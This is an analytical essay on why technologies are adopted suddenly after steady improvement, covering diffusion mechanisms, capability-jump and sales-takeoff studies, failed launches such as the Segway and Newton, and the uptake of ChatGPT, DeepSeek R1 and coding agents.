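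Now suppose news arrives that only a good product could produce, which Frick and Ishii call a breakthrough. Everyone's expected gain rises to 1, and everyone still waiting adopts at their next opportunity. If opportunities come about once a year, 63 percent of those waiting adopt within a year and 86 percent within two. The adoption curve is steepest on the day of the news and flattens from then on, so it lacks the slow start of an S-curve.

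Users often can't provide the evidence that would settle doubts about a technology, because those doubts have stopped anyone new from adopting it. Uptake then stays at zero until evidence comes from another source, such as a public demonstration by the inventor.

When people mainly fear hidden harm, as with a new kind of surgery, no single event can reassure them. Their confidence grows with each month that passes without a disaster, and many wait for others to take the risk first. Frick and Ishii show that this can produce an S-curve, because as confidence grows, the rest will keep waiting only if new patients provide information at an increasing rate. Making it easier to share experiences may not help, since it also encourages more people to wait.

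In the model, one piece of news convinces everyone, which rarely happens in practice. Eyewitness reports of the Wrights' early flights, for example, left most French experts unconvinced.

### Missing complements

A technology can also be good, well known and trusted but of little use because it needs something that is missing. Adner and Kapoor distinguish a product's performance as developed from its performance as used. An electric car's performance as developed depends on its battery and design, but its performance as used also depends on where the driver can charge it.

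Suppose electric cars gain 20 miles of range every year, but a region has no public chargers until the fifth year, when a company opens a hundred of them. Local drivers get the benefit of five years' progress at once. The cars suddenly become more useful in that region, though their range has grown steadily, and they may now be useful enough for many more people to buy one.

Katz and Shapiro give an older example. Foreign carmakers at first sold fewer cars in a new market because buyers knew that fewer garages serviced those cars and that those garages had less experience. More garages would have attracted more buyers, but garages needed buyers first. The need for a complementary service can therefore also create a network effect.

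Adner and Kapoor tested their account on the machines that print circuit patterns onto computer chips. Ten new generations of this equipment came out between 1972 and 2009. Each performed better than the one it was meant to replace, and the chipmakers knew about every one and were eager for better machines. Ignorance, doubt and low quality therefore can't explain why some generations took over quickly, some slowly and some never. Adner and Kapoor explain the differences by how much trouble the new generation's complements caused and how much room the old generation still had to improve. Ten cases from one industry with a few expert customers is a small sample, but these cases make it unusually easy to rule out other explanations.

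Older technologies often keep improving, sometimes because their complements improve. Petrol cars have gained from better engines, better fuel pumps and cleaner fuels. A new technology then has to catch up with one that is still getting better. If the old technology has stopped improving but the new one still lacks a complement it needs, use of the new one should stay low for a long time and then rise fast when the complement arrives.

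### Telling the mechanisms apart

Since so many mechanisms can produce an S-curve, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Three questions separate most of them.

| Mechanism | Who adopts first? | What sets off rapid uptake? | What happens if the product stops improving and its price stops falling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Those who gain most | Quality or price reaches a level where many thresholds lie | Uptake stops |
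| Word of mouth | Those who know users | No particular event | Uptake continues |
| Network effects | Those who gain most | Use passes the tipping point | Uptake continues only if it is past the tipping point |
| Public proof | Those who get the first chance | Convincing news on a known date | Uptake continues |
| Missing complements | Those who already have the complement | The complement arrives | Uptake can still rise as complements improve |

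The table leaves out speciation because it works on a longer timescale and can lead to any of the mechanisms listed there. The sign of speciation is that the technology changed little before the move and a lot after it.

**The Wright flights** fit the public proof explanation best. Wilbur's machine was not new, so it had not just become good enough for people to want it. French builders had also long neglected the published descriptions, which counts against word of mouth. As in Frick and Ishii's model, the proof had to come from the inventors, because nobody else had a machine that could provide it.

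But proof that something works leads people to adopt it only if their other requirements are already met, so the burst of adoption was confined to builders and enthusiasts. One could estimate how much the flights mattered as proof and how much as instruction by comparing builders who watched Wilbur fly with builders who only read reliable reports that he had. If proof was what mattered, both groups should have changed their designs about equally fast.

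**Mosaic** is harder to classify. The browser was a complement to the web, and owners of Windows PCs and Macintoshes had largely lacked one. If that lack was the main obstacle, their use of the web should have risen sharply in the autumn of 1993, while use on Unix workstations, which already had Mosaic, continued as before. Matthew Gray's count can't test this because it covered websites, not readers.

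The web had an indirect network effect, because websites and readers attracted each other. But its growth in 1993 does not look like Cabral's leap, which ends with most potential users on board, because the web still had few users a year later. Word of mouth would produce this kind of steady exponential growth from a tiny base, and a weak network effect could look much the same. The acceleration of 1995 and 1996 is more likely to have been a tipping point, though it had other possible causes.

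The rapid growth of web connections at the Berkeley laboratory could mean that each user was making more connections as the web gained content, or that more of the staff had started using it. If we had a count of the laboratory's web users as well as its connections, we could apply Cabral's test of average use to find out which.

**The iPhone** involved different mechanisms at different times. Its borrowed parts are a good example of speciation because they moved from larger devices into a phone, where power and screen space were limited.

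The jump in sales in July 2008 looks more like a threshold effect, because many Americans who had held back at the old upfront price evidently bought at the subsidized one. But faster data, a complement the first model lacked, arrived at the same time. Sales in countries where only the price or only the data speed changed would show which mattered more. The network effect between apps and buyers came in the following years.

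The iPhone's launch in June 2007 mainly affected other phone makers. It may have proved to them that a touchscreen phone could sell, or it may have started an information cascade, in which people copy an earlier choice instead of relying on their own judgement. *Models of Technology Diffusion* (Geroski, 1999) describes models in which several versions of a technology compete until one is selected, and adopters then follow the herd. Companies that wanted proof of demand would have waited for the sales figures, which were modest at first. Google's quick turn to touchscreens is therefore slight evidence of copying, although good engineers might have been convinced by using the phone's browser for a few minutes.

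## How typical are these cases?

People remember the Wright brothers' flights, Mosaic and the iPhone because the technologies spread afterwards, so these cases can't show how often such launches succeed. Suppose companies launch 50 heavily publicized products over ten years, and 5 of them catch on quickly. Twenty years later, most people can name the 5 successes and perhaps one spectacular failure. Judging from memory, they would say that five in six launches succeeded, when only one in ten did.

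A fair estimate would need a list of launches drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers have instead studied the narrower questions of how often capability jumps and how long successful products are on sale before many people buy them.

### Jumps in capability

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridge spans to chess programs. The researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain a discontinuity. They measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, and judged whether the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to stand out clearly.

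The researchers found 88 jumps equal to more than ten years of progress, but only 20 were clear. Of those 20, 14 exceeded a century of progress, and ten events produced all 14. These 14 jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends studied, or 32 percent.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
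| The ship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
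| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps led to very little use. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send a 98-word message and failed after about a month. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years, until new owners used it to lay the second cable. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, was too inaccurate to reliably hit targets smaller than a city.

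The 32 percent figure is the share of trends that had such a jump at any time in the period the researchers studied, which for tall structures was thousands of years. The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a clear, century-sized jump in any year, or about 1 percent per decade. The rate for technology in general is probably lower because the researchers picked promising trends, although they may have missed some jumps in trends they followed only briefly.

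AI Impacts also warns that many of its sources are unreliable and that the collection probably contains many minor errors. The choice of baseline can matter even more than the data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a trend that assumes ships grew at a steady rate. But British warships had been growing faster and faster, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

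Single features of products jumped much more often than overall performance. Of the 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, 13 contained a jump of more than ten years and 11 a jump of more than a century. Of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day, only two contained any jump. (These counts include unclear jumps, but apparently leave out two very doubtful ones in early cotton gins.)

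This makes sense, because engineers can push one feature a long way by sacrificing others, as the makers of the Paris Gun did with accuracy. But six performance trends are too few to prove much. Also, at least 37 of the 73 jumps in product features came from six trends, two for the size of British warships and four for the height of structures. The size of a ship or structure depends heavily on what somebody is willing to pay for.

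### Famous inventions with small jumps

Aeroplane speed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump worth more than ten years of progress. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, beat the previous record by about 310 miles per hour. Records had been rising by 16 miles per hour a year, so this was 19 years of progress at once. Few people outside aviation have heard of it. The Wrights' flights produced no such jump, though speed is a poor measure of their main achievement, which was control.

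Penicillin cured syphilis, but AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in reducing American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Doctors already had a drug that worked, but it was terrible to take, and penicillin's main advantage was that patients were more likely to go through with the treatment. Deaths also measure impact rather than capability. Penicillin may still have brought a jump in treating other conditions, such as infected wounds.

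Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is reputed to have transformed the American South. The researchers' best estimate is that it put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend. Two obscure gins, from 1747 and 1788, appear to have made jumps of more than a thousand years each, though the jumps may only reflect missing records of even earlier gins. American cotton production was growing about as fast before Whitney's gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

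Some famous technologies did make a measured jump in performance. Nuclear weapons are the most obvious example, though their jump was in energy per weight. They do not seem to have been clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect, but the evidence on cost is weak.

### The Atlantic flight of 1919

One of the ten large jumps came from two kinds of gradual progress. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across the Atlantic in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners. AI Impacts estimates that the jump equaled 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that the record speed had been rising by less than a quarter of a knot a year.

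But aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. The Wrights' 1903 aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships, too little to count as a jump.

Over the next sixteen years aeroplanes gained speed much faster than ships did, but this did not affect the Atlantic record because no aeroplane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so without stopping. Their range was also growing gradually, and when it reached the width of the ocean, all the earlier gains in speed showed up in the record on the same day.

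Whether progress jumped therefore depends on the measure. The speed of crossing the Atlantic jumped in those years, although the speed of aeroplanes rose smoothly. The range needed for the crossing worked like an adoption threshold, except that it depended on the task rather than on a buyer.

Anyone who had plotted range and speed separately could have predicted the jump. Intercontinental missiles were even more predictable. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to reach about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the first one with enough range was bound to break the speed record.

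Adoption took much longer than the jump in flight distance. Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in 1919 in an aircraft that put range above nearly everything else, and airlines did not begin regular passenger flights across the North Atlantic until 1939.

### How long new products wait for buyers

Marketing researchers call the point when a new product's sales shift from slow to rapid growth the sales takeoff. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) looked for this point in 31 kinds of household durables. Sales turned sharply upward at takeoff, rising by more than 400 percent on average, instead of following the smooth curve that textbooks usually drew.

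Sixteen products introduced after the Second World War took off an average of six years after their introduction. By then their prices had fallen to 63 percent of the original level, but only 1.7 percent of the potential market had bought one. Products introduced before the war took off after 18 years.

*The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) covers a broader group of 30 American consumer and industrial innovations. *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007) lists the dates for each of them, from the sewing machine of 1849 to the optical disc drive of 1984. Those dates give an average wait of 14 years and a median of 10.

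| Product | First sold | Takeoff | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 1890 | 1909 | 19 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1911 | 1934 | 23 |
| Electric blanket | 1915 | 1952 | 37 |
| Radio | 1919 | 1923 | 4 |
| Microwave oven | 1970 | 1976 | 6 |
| Personal computer | 1974 | 1982 | 8 |
| Compact disc player | 1983 | 1985 | 2 |
| Mobile phone | 1983 | 1986 | 3 |

Sales of personal computers nearly quadrupled in 1982, to more than 3 million. The machines had been on sale for eight years by then, getting about 20 percent cheaper each year.

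Products have been taking off sooner. The 15 innovations that went on sale before 1946 took 19 years on average to take off, and the 15 later ones took 9, a similar change to the one Golder and Tellis found. Part of this may come from how the researchers chose their products, since they could include recent products only if they had taken off quickly. A product from 1980 that needed 18 years to take off would not yet have been a success in 1997, so they would have left it out.

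The pattern also appears outside the United States. *The international takeoff of new products* covers ten kinds of product in 16 European countries and reports that most had a distinct takeoff, again after an average of six years. *Global Takeoff of New Products* covers 16 products in 31 countries and reports that the time to takeoff was shortest in Japan and Norway and differed greatly between rich and poor countries.

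So a long quiet period followed by a sudden rise in sales is normal for successful products, even without a famous launch. The three usual examples are less typical in that each had one well-known event near the rise. Most products in these studies had been on sale for years before their sales took off, and even the iPhone's sales did not jump until its second launch.

### Falling prices or new competitors?

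Golder and Tellis found that price was strongly related to when a product's sales took off. Many products took off near a price of $1,000, $500 or $100, which would make sense if many buyers set their limits at round numbers. However, Golder and Tellis acknowledge that prices and sales affect each other, so the link does not prove that lower prices caused the takeoffs.

Agarwal and Bayus argue that the arrival of new firms matters more than falling prices. In their account, the first version of a product is primitive. New firms then enter the market and improve it, and more people want the better product, whether or not it is cheaper. In all 30 markets studied, the number of firms rose before sales did, according to *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of the study. Sales of turbojet engines took off while their price was rising.

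Price cuts may even delay a takeoff. Bayus and colleagues found that fewer firms entered markets where prices were falling quickly, presumably because they expected less profit. After accounting for this, they estimated that faster price cuts were associated with longer waits before takeoff.

The evidence that competitors shorten the wait is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers measured entry by taking the share of each year's firms that were new and averaging it over the wait. The average was 81 percent for compact disc players, which had a two-year wait, and 6 percent for electric blankets, which had a 37-year wait. Every firm in a new market is new in the first year, and that year makes up half of a two-year average but very little of a 37-year one. Products with short waits would therefore probably show high entry rates even if competitors made no difference.

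Firms may also enter because they expect a boom. Bayus and colleagues tried to account for this by using patents to help predict entry, and found that patenting grew fastest before the rush of new firms. But patents may also reflect how promising a technology looks. New firms therefore seem to be a useful sign of an approaching takeoff, but they may or may not cause it.

### Adoption across countries

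Technologies take much longer to spread around the world. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when each of 166 countries adopted 15 major technologies from the past two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after it was invented.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so the estimates are based on how its use grew afterwards. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then flatten, so if it has flattened in one country but is still rising steeply in another, the second country probably started later. An earlier version of the study, Comin and Hobijn (2008), dates the adoption of steam and motor ships to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The method gave usable results for only about two thirds of the country-technology pairs.

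The lags have been getting shorter for two centuries. On average, a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter. This held equally before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before computers. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

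| Technology | Invented | Average lag in years | Lag for the fastest tenth of countries | Lag by which nine tenths had adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 32 or less | 180 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 1 or less | 92 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 or less | 66 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 28 | 6 or less | 53 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 or less | 17 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 or less | 9 |

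The newest technologies make the trend look stronger than it is. Fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks have an average lag of only two years, but they date from 2009 and the data end in 2023, so no country could have shown a lag of more than 14 years. The cut-off can't explain the short lags for personal computers, which have been around for much longer. Electric cars and solar power are exceptions to the trend, with average lags of 37 and 56 years, counting from early versions that were far from ready for ordinary buyers.

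A short lag also doesn't mean many people use the technology. Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. Fink and colleagues estimated that developing economies use technologies about half as much as advanced ones, although the gap has closed for recent mobile networks.

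A launch can therefore look sudden in the country where it happened and still be part of a slow spread around the world. The average lags measure when use began in a country, not how quickly it then grew, so they can't show how sudden adoption was there.

### Launches that did not lead to mass use

The Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter, received a great deal of publicity. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, presented it on American television in December 2001 after months of rumours, and expected to be selling 10,000 a week by the end of 2002. When the company recalled every Segway in September 2006, there were only about 23,500 of them, less than three weeks' sales at the rate Kamen had forecast. The total had reached about 140,000 when production ended in 2020.

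The Segway worked as Kamen said it would, and anyone who saw it could tell that it balanced. But it cost about $5,000, and riders had nowhere obvious to use it, since it was slow for the road and some cities, including San Francisco, banned it from pavements. A demonstration could convince people that the machine worked, but it couldn't remove these obstacles.

Apple began selling the Newton MessagePad, a pocket computer that read handwriting, for about $700 in August 1993, more than a year after first presenting it. Apple sold roughly 50,000 in the first few months, compared with about 1.4 million iPhones in a similar period in 2007. The Newton misread handwriting so often that comedians and cartoonists made fun of it, and Apple dropped it in 1998.

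The idea behind the Newton was better than the product. In 1996 Palm released the Pilot, a smaller pocket organizer that cost $299 and avoided the handwriting problem by having users learn a simplified alphabet. It sold about a million units in a year and a half. Studying only one of these products would be misleading, because the Newton alone would suggest that people did not want pocket computers, and the Pilot alone might suggest that a good launch had created the market overnight.

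Google introduced Google Glass, glasses with a small screen and a camera, to the public in 2012 with a live skydiving stunt. It stopped selling the $1,500 version to consumers in January 2015 and never published sales figures. The missing figures add to the selection problem, because companies readily announce sales figures for hits but seldom for failures.

### Could anyone have picked the successes in advance?

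Publicity would not have helped much, because the Segway had plenty of it. We can't answer the question from the takeoff studies either, because they include only products that eventually succeeded. When a product is introduced, Golder and Tellis's model can predict the year it will take off with an average error of 1.9 years, but only for products that do take off.

Bayus and colleagues reply that their sample includes products that looked like failures for a long time. Someone compiling it in 1925 would have considered the vacuum cleaner a failure, because it had barely sold in 14 years on the market, but it took off nine years later. They also tested for bias by grouping their products by the length of the wait and the size of the takeoff. But comparing slow successes with fast ones can't show how either differs from a failure. The vacuum cleaner does show that low early sales are poor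 evidence that a product has failed for good.

The most promising clue is whether people were already adopting the technology before the famous launch. They were already taking up the web before Mosaic and smartphones before the iPhone, but the Segway had no such existing users. This clue would have been less helpful with the Newton, because electronic organizers were already on sale and the market for them did grow, but Palm got most of the benefit. Early growth may therefore be more useful for predicting whether a type of product will succeed than which company's version will.

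The aeroplane doesn't fit well either. Hardly anyone was flying before August 1908, though there were already prizes and would-be buyers. Five cases chosen with hindsight can't show how reliable the clue is. To find out, somebody would have to list heavily publicized launches as they happen, record how fast each type of product was already growing, and check the results at least 25 years later, because the vacuum cleaner would still have counted as a failure after 20.

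## Have AI launches brought sudden uptake on top of steady capability?

ChatGPT's launch brought sudden uptake of a technology that had been improving steadily. ChatGPT gained a million users in five days, although programmers had been able to use closely related models for most of 2022. Later launches fit this pattern less well. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, changed who could use an advanced model much more than it changed what the best models could do. Coding agents spread over many months and releases.

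### The models before ChatGPT

A language model writes by predicting one word after another. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in mid-2020, could already draft essays, summarize articles and write simple code. At first OpenAI admitted only selected programmers from a waiting list, who sent requests from their own software or typed into a web page called the Playground. OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, but users still had to open a developer account and pay for what they used once a trial credit ran out.

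In March 2021, OpenAI reported that tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3 and more than 300 applications used it. So uptake had begun on a small scale before ChatGPT launched, as it had before the launches that popularized the web and smartphones.

GPT-3 was also awkward to use. It continued whatever text it was given, so a question might produce a list of further questions. In January 2022 OpenAI gave developers versions that followed instructions. It had trained these further to give the kinds of answer people preferred, using good answers people had written and their rankings of the model's attempts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the next generation, GPT-3.5, to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT.

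### What changed on 30 November 2022

ChatGPT was a version of GPT-3.5 with further training on conversations. It ran in a chat window, where users could ask follow-up questions, and it was free to anyone who signed up in the countries OpenAI served.

Heaven reports in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that OpenAI's staff saw ChatGPT as only a more polished version of a two-year-old technology and a way to collect feedback. OpenAI already had a better model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, but did not release it until March 2023.

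The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) recounts that OpenAI announced the chatbot with a blog post and a single tweet from its chief executive, Sam Altman. One of the chatbot's developers recalled that it "couldn't even do arithmetic". According to a Forbes interview quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI nearly didn't release it, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said nobody there had thought it was really useful. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Willison gathers from press reports that OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid being upstaged by other companies.

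Two earlier products help to show which of the changes mattered. The Playground offered similar models without the free chat window, and few people outside the software business used it. Meta's BlenderBot 3, launched in August 2022, was a free chatbot that American adults could try on the web, but its answers were much weaker and interest soon faded. A good model was apparently not enough without easy access, and easy access was not enough without a good model. (The comparison is rough, since the products differed in other ways too.)

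Price, access and attention all changed suddenly that day, but capability did not. The chat window was a missing complement, like charging stations for electric cars, and it gave the public access to more than two years of progress at once. It also made the product easy to demonstrate, because anyone who doubted a friend's account could type in their own question.

### One million, 30 million or 100 million users?

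Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Brockman announced that it had reached a million users within five days.

The best-known figure for ChatGPT's early growth, 100 million users in two months, came from analysts at the bank UBS. They based it on estimates by Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic partly through people's browser extensions. Two people with knowledge of OpenAI's own figures told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 30 million users at about that time, and roughly five million visits a day. Willison considers this lower figure much more reliable. That seems right, because an outside estimate has to scale up from a sample and may count one person's phone and laptop as two users.

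Even the smaller figure represents a sudden rise, since going from one million to 30 million users in about eight weeks takes nearly five doublings, or one every eleven or twelve days. Five million visits a day among 30 million users is an average of one visit per user every six days, which suggests that many people were only trying it out.

OpenAI itself first claimed 100 million users in November 2023, a year after the launch, counting people who used ChatGPT in a given week. In October 2025 it reported 800 million, so most users arrived long after the launch, as with the iPhone. The number of weekly users doubled about every eight months. That growth rate was far lower than in the first two months, but about 30 million people were joining each month, compared with 15 million at the start.

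### Was capability steady?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many standard tests into one score. Epoch AI has extended it back to December 2021, so it covers ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The best models improved by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 a year after that. The index shows no break at ChatGPT's launch, but the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain and could hide a small jump.

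GPT-4, released in March 2023, was a larger step. It scored 126, against 113 for the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI offered that June. At 8 points a year, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users by then, and OpenAI at first offered GPT-4 only to paying subscribers.

The clearest change of slope came in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. A reasoning model works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the best models without reasoning and another to the best reasoning models. The first line rose by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On the release date, the second line was almost 5 points above the first. This discontinuity equaled about nine months of progress at the earlier rate, far below AI Impacts'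 ten-year threshold.

| Model | Released | Score | Fitted trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 123 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | 131 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 | 133 (old line), 137 (new line) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 141 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 140 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 154 |
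| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 |

The index has stayed close to the new line since then. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. By 23 October 2026, GPT-6 Astra shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The line predicted a score of 167 for that date.

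To measure AI capability, the nonprofit METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks, then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a given model would succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's time horizon. METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled every 197 days since 2019, or every 131 days counting only models since 2023. The horizon grows less than fourfold in a year at the first rate and about sevenfold at the second.

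By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version with much longer tasks. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that exponential growth continued on tasks that a computer can check. But the models did worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

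The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But even an unchanged doubling time need not mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model's time horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain. The best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute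 range in 2023 and 2024. If their horizons have kept doubling as quickly since, the underlying progress has probably sped up.

Progress may also have sped up again inside the leading companies. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research.

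Epoch's scores suggest that Anthropic was partly catching up. Its best model was about 5 points below the line in September 2025, and Claude Fable 5 was slightly above it the following June. Anthropic's models therefore gained about 22 points a year, while the best score from any company rose from 150 in October 2025 to about 166 a year later, which is close to the usual pace. However, METR saw evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors found most informative, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

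All these measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares task lengths estimated from the index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and Naam reports that the gap is growing. Usefulness at work may therefore be improving more slowly than test scores, which makes it less likely that a sudden jump in usefulness caused any sudden rise in use.

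### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, on 27 January, its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. Shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell 17 percent that day, and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

R1 scored 140 on Epoch's index, three points below o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. The trend line had passed 140 in November.

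For people who did not pay for AI, the change was much larger. OpenAI kept o1 for paying subscribers, but DeepSeek's app was free. DeepSeek charged developers less than 4 percent of OpenAI's price, and anyone could download R1 and run it themselves. Less than a month earlier, DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had scored 133, so users of free, downloadable models gained in that time what would have taken about a year at the pace usual before reasoning models.

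Investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips if a good model could be made so cheaply. But DeepSeek had already said in a December technical report that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, and Nvidia's shares had not collapsed then. The app's popularity seems to have drawn attention to a claim that had been public for a month, much as Wilbur's flights drew attention to the published accounts of wing warping.

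DeepSeek also published a description of how it trained R1, which gave other developers instructions to follow. Four months earlier, OpenAI had shown with o1 that training a model to reason worked, but had kept most of its method secret. So this time, the proof that such training worked and the instructions for doing it came from different companies.

An app store ranking only compares apps' recent downloads, so it can't show how many people kept using R1. R1's launch is better evidence of a sudden change in price, access and attention than of a lasting rise in uptake.

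### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run a program, read the error messages and try again. Earlier tools, such as GitHub Copilot, mostly suggested the next few lines of code. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025 and to everyone that May. OpenAI and others released competing agents in the same months.

Anthropic reported that Claude Code was earning revenue at an annual rate of more than $500 million by August 2025, $1 billion by November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. Companies calculate such rates by multiplying recent revenue, so the figures don't show what customers paid over the past year. The rate roughly doubled in the first three months and more than doubled in the next three.

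Steady improvement could produce this rise if people adopt a tool only once it works well enough. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps to finish a job, any mistake ruins the job, and each new version makes half as many mistakes as the last.

| Mistakes per 100 steps | Jobs finished correctly |
|---|---|
| 8 | 2% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 78% |

A programmer who wants an agent to succeed more often than it fails would ignore the first three versions and adopt the fourth. The numbers are only illustrative, because real agents can correct some of their mistakes. But on long tasks, a steady fall in errors produces a rapid rise in success, and many programmers have similar tasks.

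Programmers often date the change to late 2025, particularly to the release of Claude Opus 4.5 that November. The model's overall score was 4 points below the trend, but a general index can miss a lead in one field. In Lee's separate scores for software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Astra was two points ahead overall. Three points is only two or three months of progress, so crossing a threshold still seems a better explanation than a leap in coding ability.

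Lower prices probably helped too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. But we can't tell from revenue how many people started using agents, because existing users may have given them more work. Stewart also reports that spending on AI coding soared within OpenAI, where everyone had presumably heard of the product long before. That looks more like heavier use by each person than growth in the number of users.

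Coding agents had no single launch that brought sudden uptake, as ChatGPT's did on 30 November 2022. Mostly programmers heard about them, many could use them through accounts they already had, and uptake rose quickly over several releases. Coding agents resemble the household products that took off years after going on sale, but they took only about six months.

### Do frequent releases smooth the pattern?

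New models now appear so often that a single launch seldom brings a large change in capability. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for about a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, eleven models set a new record, one every seven weeks on average. They raised the record by an average of 1.8 points, and by about 3 at most. The margin of error on a single score is often larger than these gains.

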